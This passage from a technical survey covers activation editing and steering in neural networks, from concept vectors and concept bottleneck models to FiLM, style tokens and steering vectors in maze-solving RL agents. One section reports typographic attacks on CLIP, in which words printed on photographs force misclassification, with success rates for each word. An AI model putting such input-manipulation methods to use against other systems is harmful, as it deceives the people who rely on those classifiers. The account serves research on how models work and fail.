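On natural images, the projection slightly reduced accuracy. A network that classified faces as male or female with 94.02 per cent accuracy partly relied on shirt collars as a sign of men. Projecting out the collar direction at layer 10 corrected 8.4 per cent of the errors on men and 3.1 per cent of those on women, but it introduced errors on 0.4 per cent of the men and 0.9 per cent of the women previously classified correctly. If men and women are equally common and equally often misclassified, that means about three errors corrected and six new ones per 1,000 faces. Some loss is expected, because collars help the network classify test photographs with the same bias as the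 training set. But the edit also reduced the influence of uncovered ears, which suggests that the direction contained more than collars.

### Why a classifier's normal can miss the concept

Training a linear classifier finds the weights that best separate two sets of images. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these weights can point away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

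Suppose a concept raises the first of two units by 1 and has no effect on the second. Both units also vary for unrelated reasons, such as the brightness of the photograph, with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, exactly the effect of the concept. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to the inverse of the covariance matrix times this difference:

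$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second unit contains no information about the concept, but much of the noise in the first unit can be predicted from it, and the classifier subtracts that noise. The gap between the two groups stays at 1, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. With equal numbers in each group and normally distributed noise, accuracy rises from 69 to 80 per cent. Subtracting the noise also turns the classifier's direction 39 degrees away from the concept's, which makes it worse for editing.

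This error affects both uses described so far. If a class score depends only on the second unit, the concept does not affect it, but the derivative along $w$ is negative for every image. The TCAV score would be 0, wrongly suggesting that the concept lowers the class score. Projecting out $w$ also fails. If clean images average $(0, 0)$ and images with the cue average $(1, 0)$, the projection moves the second average to $(0.39, 0.49)$. This leaves 39 per cent of the cue and shifts a unit that the cue does not affect. Projecting out the difference of means moves the second average to $(0, 0)$.

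The scale of a unit's activations also matters. If they become ten times as large, the concept's effect on that unit also grows tenfold, but an unpenalised logistic regression makes the unit's weight ten times smaller. Rescaling the units before training helps, though Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

To test this in real networks, they inserted a cue into some images and compared the activations for the same image with and without it to find the cue's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's normal was, although the normal separated the two groups better. They also generated ten classes of cartoon birds, each recognisable only by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, so a correct test must show that this part matters. In VGG-16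 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave the clearest possible TCAV result, while the classifiers' normals gave weaker ones. In ResNet-18, all the methods succeeded.

Pahde and colleagues then used both kinds of vector to remove a cue. They first put a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, and the networks learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then fine-tuned the networks for ten rounds with $(\nabla G(h) \cdot v)^2$ added to the loss, which penalises the same slope that TCAV measures. Unlike the projection, this changes the weights. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly without a timestamp and, after the slash, the percentage for the same images with one.

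| Network | Uncorrected | Classifier's normal | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82 / 28 | 81 / 36 | 80 / 69 |
| ResNet-18 | 84 / 54 | 82 / 59 | 76 / 73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87 / 55 | 86 / 54 | 86 / 61 |

In VGG-16, the difference of means recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by two points. In ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points. Its advantage over the classifier's normal was also less consistent in other tests. When the cue was extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, the classifier's normal gave ResNet-18 the higher accuracy on brightened images (73 per cent against 67). For real plasters in the skin photographs, the choice of vector made no difference to ResNet-18's accuracy on images with plasters, and in EfficientNet-B0 the difference of means lowered accuracy by three points both with and without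 plasters. Neither network had relied much on the plasters.

Like White's smile vector, the difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of images, not just the concept. If all the images with a cue are melanomas and most of the others are not, penalising this vector could make the diagnosis less accurate. A classifier's normal is still better for detecting a concept, as opposed to changing it.

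### Correcting named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided the search for directions by assigning the concepts to units in advance. They resized one layer of a convolutional network to have one unit per concept and trained these units on labels. The lower part $F$ predicts the concepts from the image, and the upper part $G$ predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

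$$\hat{c} = F(x), \quad \hat{y} = G(\hat{c})$$

A person who sees that the network has wrongly detected a bone spur can change that one value and let $G$ compute a new answer. This change clamps a unit whose meaning the designers chose.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the network grades arthritis on a four-level scale from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. For the birds, it chooses among 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

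- **Independent:** $F$ learns to predict the concepts, and $G$ learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** $F$ learns first, and $G$ then learns from the concepts that $F$ predicts.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the errors in the concepts.

The table gives the errors before any correction, as root mean squared error for the X-rays and as the percentage of wrong answers for the birds. The standard network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

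| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The bottleneck does not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but on the birds even joint training gives slightly lower accuracy than the standard network. An attribute error of 3.4 per cent means that about four of a bird's 112 attributes are wrong, and a person could correct these. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the wrong values with the true ones, which raised accuracy well above that of the standard network.

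Correcting more concepts should reduce the average error, but a single correction can make a prediction worse. If $G$ is linear and two wrong concepts shift the predicted grade by +0.6 and −0.5, the total error is only 0.1. Correcting the first concept alone increases the error to 0.5, while correcting both removes it. The order therefore matters when someone has time for only a few corrections, and choosing well requires knowing how $G$ uses each concept. This is easier to see in a small decision tree, where each prediction follows from a short series of questions. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares several tree-based models as stand-ins for $G$ on the bird data.

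Koh and colleagues found that independent, sequential and joint training lead to different trade-offs between accuracy with and without corrections. One possible reason is that $G$ receives different inputs. With independent training, $G$ learns from true values, so a correction gives it the kind of input it was trained on. With sequential or joint training on the birds, $G$ receives an unbounded score $\ell$ for each attribute, and the attribute's probability is $\sigma(\ell)$. A probability of 1 would require an infinite score, so the experimenter has to choose a finite score to represent "yes". A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of 2.9 and 0.999 to 6.9, so this choice can more than double the effect of the same correction.

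### Hidden information in concept units

One objection to these models is leakage, where a concept unit can carry information besides its concept. Suppose the unit for red wings outputs 2.0 for one red-winged species and 2.3 for another. Both values mean "red", but $G$ can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Changing the value then also erases this second signal, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to wing colour.

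Joint training makes leakage more likely because it also adjusts the concept units to reduce the error in the final answer. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so each concept's error counts a hundredth as much as the species error. Joint training lowered the species error by 4.4 points compared with sequential training, while the attribute error hardly changed. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would small improvements in the attributes that best distinguish species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two datasets and values of $\lambda$, and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on $\lambda$.

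Independent training largely answers the objection for $G$, because $G$ is trained only on true concept values and so has no opportunity to learn a hidden code. Compared with joint training, it lowers accuracy on bird species by 4.1 points and slightly increases the error on X-rays.

It does not ensure that $F$ looks at the right part of the image. Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same attributes, so $F$ can predict wing colour correctly by recognising the species from its beak. The wing-colour unit would then keep the same value even if the wings changed colour. Correcting that value would still work, because $G$ responds to it regardless of how $F$ computed it. But a person can't always tell the correct value from the photograph, for example when the bird's belly is hidden. The X-ray concepts are labelled separately for each image, so they are less prone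 to both problems.

### Choosing concepts before or after training

Concept activation vectors can test a concept that nobody had considered when the network was trained. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept to show that GoogLeNet associates dumbbells with arms. By contrast, a concept bottleneck model needs every training image labeled for every concept, which meant more than 360,000 labels for the X-rays, and it can't be used to test a concept that wasn't labeled.

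In return, the designers know where each concept is and that the answer depends on it. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts and the answer side by side. Its error on bird species was 16.2 per cent, the lowest of all their models, so learning the concepts was useful even without a bottleneck. But changing its predicted concepts doesn't change its answer, which it computes separately.

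Directions found after training fall between these two cases. The network may use them, but it can also store the same information elsewhere, and editing along them may disturb other features, as editing the collar direction disturbed ears. Linear probes in the standard network got about ten attributes wrong per bird, while the bottleneck got about four wrong. Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts are hard to find in an ordinary network. But the comparison favours the bottleneck, because they trained all of $F$ to predict the attributes, while the probes could only read what the standard network had already learned.

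A bottleneck handles spurious cues poorly because its units represent only the features people list. A dermatologist listing the features of a mole would not include a plaster beside it, so no unit would represent plasters. The plaster could still distort the network's estimates of the listed features, and someone would have to correct those estimates image by image. A projection can remove the direction that represents plasters for all images at once, but only after someone has noticed that the network uses plasters as a cue.

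## Changing representations that join text with images or sound

Koh and colleagues let a person correct an image classifier by changing the values of named units. In networks that combine images or sound with text, a word or question can determine the change instead. Some of these networks place pictures and captions in one vector space, so an experimenter can add a word's vector to a picture's. In others, one part computes vectors or scaling factors that adjust the activations of another part.

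### Subtracting "blue" from a picture

Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014), in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, trained a shared embedding space, in which a picture and a sentence that describes it have similar vectors. They took the 4,096 activations in the top hidden layer of an image classifier and mapped them linearly to 300 numbers. An LSTM turned each caption into another 300 numbers. With both vectors scaled to length 1, their dot product $s(x, v)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. For a picture $x$, its caption $v$ and a randomly chosen caption $v_k$, training minimises

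$$\max\{0,\ \alpha - s(x, v) + s(x, v_k)\}, \quad \alpha = 0.2$$

A second term does the same for a caption and a randomly chosen picture. If the right caption scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.1. If the wrong one scores 0.3, the loss is zero, so training makes no change for that pair.

For arithmetic with words and images, Kiros and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that adds up the vectors of a caption's words. Training then brings the vector $I$ of a blue car's picture close to $v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{car}}$, and that of a red car's picture close to $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{car}}$. It follows that

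$$I_{\text{blue car}} - v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{red}} \approx I_{\text{red car}}$$

The scaling to length 1 makes this inexact, but the error is small. Suppose the three word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that the blue car's vector is $(v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{car}})/\sqrt{2}$. The edited vector then has a cosine of 0.96 with the red car's vector and 0.23 with the blue car's. Adding "red" without subtracting "blue" would give a cosine of 0.85 for the red car, but 0.99 for a picture that combines all three words.

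Kiros and colleagues used the edited vector as a search query and retrieved the four stored photographs with the nearest vectors. As with the arithmetic on "king" and "queen", no network processed the edited vector further. They reported example searches and plots, but no success rate. The four photographs sometimes included a poor match. Retrieving more images and re-sorting them by their distance from the group's mean removed these poor matches.

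The original picture affects the result. Searching for "night" alone retrieved all kinds of night scenes, but subtracting "day" from a picture dominated by a building and adding "night" retrieved night images that depended on that picture. Kiros and colleagues expect sensible results only if the model recognises the picture's content, the subtracted word applies to the picture, and the collection contains a suitable image.

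The additive structure comes partly from the choice of encoder. The arithmetic did not work well with the LSTM, which doesn't simply add word vectors. But on the Flickr30K dataset, the LSTM ranked a correct caption first for 14.8 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 4.5 per cent for an earlier system that averaged word vectors. The arithmetic therefore shows that image features can be mapped onto sums of word vectors, but not that a network free to combine words differently would develop the same additive structure.

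### Turning captions into romance

Kiros's *neural-storyteller* (2015) used a similar subtraction to generate text. The program writes a short story about a picture, although its training data contained no pairs of pictures and stories. It works in four steps:

1. A shared embedding space retrieves captions that fit the picture, by default 100 of them.
2. A recurrent encoder called Skip-thought turns the captions into vectors, which provide the caption vector $x$.
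3. The program subtracts a "caption style" vector $c$ and adds a "book style" vector $b$.
4. A recurrent decoder, trained to reproduce passages from romance novels from their Skip-thought vectors, writes a story from the result.

The third step is

$$F(x) = x - c + b$$

Here $c$ is the mean vector of the captions in a large training collection, and $b$ is the mean vector of long passages from romance novels. An average caption ($x = c$) therefore becomes an average passage. Any other caption keeps its difference from the average caption, and this difference is supposed to hold the caption's content.

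The formula is the same as the one for steering with a difference of means, $h' = h + \alpha(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}})$:

| Term | In neural-storyteller | In difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Caption vector $x$, from a separate encoder | Activation at a layer of the network being steered |
| $\mu_{\text{with}}$ | Mean $b$ for novel passages | Mean for inputs with the property |
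| $\mu_{\text{without}}$ | Mean $c$ for captions | Mean for inputs without it |
| $\alpha$ | Fixed at 1 | Chosen by the experimenter |

The main difference is that the program's code uses the edited vector only to set the decoder's initial state. The decoder must then carry both the style and the subject through the rest of the story in its own state. MusicVAE, the melody network described earlier, also edits a latent code with a difference of means, but it passes the result to every bar.

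The captions and the novels differ in subject as well as style. If the novels mention love more often, $b - c$ adds love to the story along with longer sentences. One sample begins "We were barely able to catch the breeze at the beach" and soon introduces a woman in love. According to the project's notes, the vectors are sensitive to length, punctuation, vocabulary and, loosely, syntax. Kiros also supplied a mean vector for Taylor Swift's lyrics. With that vector as $b$, the sample output is a few short lines that still mention the beach and the sea breeze.

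*neural-storyteller* has no accompanying paper, and Kiros published samples but no measurements. The most important missing test is to decode $x$ without the shift, because the decoder was trained only on romance novels and might have produced romance anyway. Decoding $b$ alone would show how much of a story depends on the picture, and asking people to match stories with pictures would measure how much content survives. Nobody reported these tests, or whether the text changes gradually as one scales $b - c$. The samples show that the shifted vectors can be decoded into fairly fluent stories, but not that the shift separates style from content.

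### Letting a question scale the channels

A text can also adjust an image network directly. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, built a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks, such as "How many cyan cubes are there?" A GRU reads the question, and its final state determines a scale $\gamma_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$ for each channel $F_c$ of a convolutional network:

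$$F_c' = \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c$$

The same two numbers apply at every position in the channel. With four blocks of 128 channels, the model computes 1,024 numbers from each question. If every $\gamma_c$ is 1, this is the same as adding a vector to the activations, as in most steering. Setting $\gamma_c$ to zero removes everything the channel holds about the picture, and multiplying by a negative $\gamma_c$ flips the sign of the channel's activations.

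The network answered 97.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Its scales ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, which means the network switched off whole channels for many questions. 36 per cent of the scales were negative.

Perez and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ or $\beta$ carries more information about the question by replacing each in turn with its average over the training questions. Averaging $\beta$ reduced accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, whereas averaging $\gamma$ reduced it by 65.4 points, to about 32 per cent. A baseline that receives only the type of question reaches 41.8 per cent. Adding random noise to $\gamma$ also reduced accuracy far more than adding it to $\beta$.

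Part of this loss may come from using an average. Setting a channel's scale to its average, like clamping the channel to its mean activation, leaves it slightly on for questions that would normally switch it off. Using the scales from a different question would remove the information about the actual question while keeping a combination of scales the network normally uses.

The trained network depends on $\gamma$, but a network can learn to use $\beta$ instead. When Perez and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 1 from the start of training, accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. Fixing $\beta$ at zero lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. Restricting $\gamma$ to values between 0 and 1, so that it could only weaken a channel, gave the same accuracy as fixing it at 1.

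### Answering questions about cyan cubes

Perez and colleagues then did arithmetic on the scales and shifts. They trained the network on pictures in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. Spheres could have any colour. In the test pictures, cubes and cylinders swapped colours. To ask about cyan cubes, they combined the parameters for three questions about familiar objects. With $p$ for the full set of scales and shifts, this is

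$$p(\text{cyan cubes}) = p(\text{cyan spheres}) + p(\text{brown cubes}) - p(\text{brown spheres})$$

A program chose the three questions, but it could do so for only a third of the questions about the new pictures. The table gives percentage accuracy without training on the new combinations.

| Test questions | Parameters from the question itself | Parameters from arithmetic where possible |
|---|---|---|
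| Familiar combinations | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| New combinations, all questions | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| New combinations, questions suited to the arithmetic | 71.5 | 80.7 |

If the GRU always added one contribution for the colour and another for the shape, the arithmetic would reproduce the GRU's parameters exactly. The gain therefore shows that the GRU departs from this sum for combinations it was not trained on, and that the convolutional network often works better with the sum. When Perez and colleagues later trained the network on the new combinations, the GRU's parameters became nearly identical to those from the arithmetic, and the advantage disappeared.

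The remaining gap to 98.3 per cent may lie in the image layers, because the network had learned that cubes are never cyan, and a better version of the question can't correct an image layer that fails to represent a cyan cube. The result is still stronger evidence than a few successful examples, because it measures how often the arithmetic gives the right answer. Blending the parameters of two counting questions, one about cyan things and one about brown things, often moved the answer steadily from one count to the other.

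### Choosing a speaking style

A sentence can be read aloud in many ways, and the text alone doesn't specify which one a speech synthesiser should produce. A network trained on expressive speech tends to produce an average of these readings. *Style Tokens* (Wang, Stanton and colleagues, 2018) added a small set of learned vectors to Tacotron, a synthesiser that encodes text and then generates sound with a recurrent decoder. The vectors represent the variation that the text doesn't determine.

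During training, a second encoder compresses the recording that the synthesiser should reproduce into 128 numbers. The network compares these with each of ten style tokens $g_k$, learned vectors of 256 numbers, and computes positive weights $a_k$ that add up to 1. It adds the weighted sum to the text encoder's state at every position $t$:

$$h_t' = h_t + \sum_k a_k g_k$$

The tokens have no labels. They come to carry information about a recording's style because this helps the network reproduce the recording. *Uncovering Latent Style Factors for Expressive Speech Synthesis* (2017) had introduced style tokens a few months earlier, but that version chose them from a single moment of the decoder's output and mostly captured local changes in pitch.

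At run time, a user can replace the weighted sum with one token multiplied by a chosen number. In a model trained on 147 hours of audiobooks, one token produced faster speech and another a more animated voice. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.5 strengthened the effect, and a multiplier of −0.3 seemed to reverse it, although the weights were never negative during training. Very large multipliers could make the speech unintelligible. A user can also apply different tokens to different parts of a sentence.

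Some tokens controlled several properties at once. A token for a low voice could also slow the speech, because low voices and slow speech occurred together in the recordings. Difference vectors for faces have the same problem when smiling and gender are correlated in the photographs. Learning the vectors together with the network does not prevent this problem.

The evidence for changing speed and liveliness consists of sound samples and plots. Wang and colleagues also ran a more measurable test, using recordings to which they had added background noise and echoes. Some tokens came to represent kinds of noise and others clean speech. They picked a clean-speech token by ear, scaled it to 0.3 and asked listeners to rate how natural the speech sounded.

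| Share of noisy training recordings | Ordinary Tacotron | With one clean token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.82 | 4.08 |
| 75% | 1.82 | 3.99 |
| 90% | 1.61 | 4.03 |
| 95% | 1.35 | 4.00 |

The ordinary synthesiser scored 4.0 when trained only on clean recordings, so choosing the right token avoided nearly all the damage from noise. The noisier collections needed 20 tokens instead of 10. Rating the same synthesiser with other tokens would have separated the effect of choosing the token from the effect of training with tokens.

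The network can also choose the weights from a new recording and apply that recording's style to a different text. In a comparison on 60 audiobook sentences, listeners preferred this speech to ordinary Tacotron's by 40.6 to 32.9 per cent with one recording and by 45.0 to 33.1 per cent with another, with the remaining answers neutral. The first difference was not quite significant on a three-point scale ($p = 0.055$), but it was on a seven-point scale ($p = 0.013$). An alternative that passed the 128 numbers straight to the text encoder failed when the recording was much shorter than the new text, because it compressed the speech to match the recording's length. The tokens avoided this problem because they carried the style without the exact timing.

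### Units that respond to pictures and written words

CLIP learns a shared space for images and text from captioned pictures on the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied versions of CLIP that process images with a convolutional network and text with a transformer. They treated each channel near the end of the image network as one unit.

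Most of Goh and colleagues' results describe what activates these units. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". They could interpret 76 per cent of a sample of 50 units, while another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things. They also labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump unit to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the images that raised its activation over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. This shows what a high activation indicates, but not how CLIP uses it.

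They then changed the input by printing text on 1,000 photographs. Each attack repeated one short text eight times on each photograph and altered 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. Adding "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4 per cent of the photographs as waste containers. The attack succeeded on 62.2 per cent with "shark", 46.5 per cent with "meow" (for Siamese cat) and 36.4 per cent with "$$$" (for piggy bank).

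Goh and colleagues found the piggy-bank attack by looking for units that are sensitive to text. One unit responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes the attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire". But the experimenters activated the unit only by adding text to the picture, which changes many other units too. The attack shows that written words can override the object in the picture. To test the finance unit's role, one would leave the text in place and hold that unit at its value for the original photograph.

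The article's direct change to activations appears in a footnote. Goh and colleagues had estimated which image units contribute to which emotion words by simplifying the last steps of CLIP. If $x$ holds the activations of the image units and $t$ is the text vector, the simplified score is

$$\frac{x^\top W t}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

where $W$ is a matrix computed from CLIP's weights. The entries of $Wt$ tell how much each unit should contribute. According to this estimate, "bored" combines a unit for relaxation with one for grumpiness, and "jealous" combines success with grumpiness. For each such combination, they gave CLIP a blank image, raised the top unit and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased.

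This supports the simplified formula they wanted to check, but they gave no figures, and the test is easy to pass. They had chosen units with large positive entries in $Wt$, so raising them should increase the score unless the simplification is badly wrong. The result doesn't show how much CLIP relies on the unit for real photographs, or whether the scores of unrelated words rise as well.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues also returned to word arithmetic, turning words into pictures of text and running them through the image network. The "king" and "queen" calculation worked in some cases once they ignored units that respond to spelling. They thought arithmetic mixing words and images should also be possible, as Kiros and colleagues had found in their smaller model, but did not report a test. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*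 (2023) later removed concepts from image captions by editing the activations of multimodal neurons inside a transformer.

### Editing a network or using its controls

The network learns during training to respond to style tokens and FiLM's scales, so their success doesn't show that a network trained without them would contain a usable direction for speaking speed or for cubes. However, two experiments used these controls in ways that training had not covered. Wang and colleagues multiplied tokens by negative numbers, and Perez and colleagues built settings for unseen combinations from the settings for familiar ones. Only the second experiment has a measured success rate.

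neural-storyteller and the footnote on CLIP edit finished networks without a control made for the purpose. The storyteller's decoder does expect a vector as input, but nobody trained it on captions shifted towards novels. These two cases are closer to later steering, and they have the weakest evidence, a handful of samples in one and an unquantified check in the other. The retrieval of red cars edits a vector after the network has finished computing it, and the words written on photographs change only the input.

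## Redirecting game-playing agents through their activations

When a network plays a game, each action it chooses changes its next input, so a small edit to its activations can change where it ends up many moves later. The networks in this section, called agents, learned to play by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error to make actions that lead to a reward more probable. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the available actions.

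### Blinding an agent to one hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory. From a single 64 by 64 pixel image, it computes the probabilities of nine actions and a value, which estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for each time step this takes.

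To find out which objects affect the value, Hilton and colleagues measured how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributes to it. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F(a)$ the value that the upper layers compute from them. The contributions are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha \odot a$$

The integral runs over the activations as they are scaled from zero to their actual values, and the contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues collected these contributions for a few thousand images and reduced them to a handful of directions, each a weighted combination of channels. They identified what each direction responded to by looking at the images that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

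Hilton and colleagues then projected out one direction at a time, much as Anders and colleagues projected spurious cues out of image classifiers. They did this by editing the next layer's weights rather than the activations, which has the same effect. Each direction lay almost entirely in one channel, so removing it nearly switched off that channel.

If a direction represents buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave the rest of its play unchanged. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

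| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Both edits caused the predicted failures. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but the third agent hit right-moving enemies eight times as often as the original did. They note that enemies can change direction, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted. The table doesn't distinguish these cases from a true side effect.

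The edit also made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit therefore caused only about 39 per cent of the extra collisions that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50 per cent before other abilities suffered, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in some other way.

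### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Hilton and colleagues removed one of their agent's abilities, whereas Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to change where an agent went. They studied a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

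The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a single point, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was further away, both in steps and in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that has to walk the corridors, so the policy seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks in the picture.

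A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese. To test what these 11 channels do, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels hold only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

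Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. The position of the cheese therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all. The 40 per cent includes any change of action, so it is not a success rate for steering. It could also understate the channels' influence, since the best first step may be the same for two positions of the cheese.

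A second test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes, and replaced 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese could be anywhere. But replacing them still had 70 per cent of that effect when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis predicts a bigger difference. They suggest that the channels they selected may also strongly affect the agent's actions for other reasons.

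### Sending the agent to a chosen square

Mini and colleagues then edited the channels by hand. In channel 55, one of the eleven, they took the activation that corresponds to a chosen square and set it to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

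To measure this, they removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn and calculated the probability of the agent's taking the direct route there. Longer routes have lower probabilities simply because they have more steps, so the measure is the geometric mean over the $n$ steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It was 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

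A small difference in the mean can matter a good deal on a long route. If the agent chose the correct action with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it would follow the whole route without a mistake only 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. Neither mean shows how often the agent arrives, because it could still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, which the measure does not count.

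The edit raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but squares further from that route remained harder to target. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels. Similar redundancy limited ablations in image networks. The artificial pattern may explain part of the gap, since real cheese doesn't produce one isolated high value per channel. Researchers could separate the two explanations by copying the eleven channels' activations from a maze with cheese on the target square and measuring the path probability again.

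### A vector for the cheese and one for the corner

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with difference vectors, which they called steering vectors, a term from earlier work on language models. Let $A(m, c, s)$ be the activations of the same layer for maze $m$, with the cheese at $c$ and the agent at $s$. Let $s_0$ be the agent's starting square and $\varnothing$ stand for no cheese. The cheese vector is

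$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

They calculated it once per maze and added it, multiplied by $\alpha$, at every square the agent might visit.

For the second vector, they altered the maze to make a square further up in the top-right corner reachable. With $m'$ for the altered maze, the vector is

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m', \varnothing, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0)$$

(The main text of the paper prints the two terms in the opposite order. The order here follows its appendix and fits the results, since adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner.)

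The formula has cheese in one maze and none in the other. If that is also what Mini and colleagues computed, the vector mixes two changes:

$$v_{\text{corner}} = \left[A(m', \varnothing, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)\right] - v_{\text{cheese}}$$

Adding it would then both open a path to the corner and remove the cheese, and either change could send the agent to the corner.

They tested both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

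| Edit | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Changing the strength $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference. In one maze, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

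Subtracting the cheese vector is certain to work at the starting square. By definition, $A(m, c, s_0) - v_{\text{cheese}}$ equals $A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$, so the upper layers receive the same input as they would if there were no cheese. The experiment tests whether the same vector still works once the agent has moved. In most of the examples, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in one maze it did not.

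### Whether the vectors represent goals

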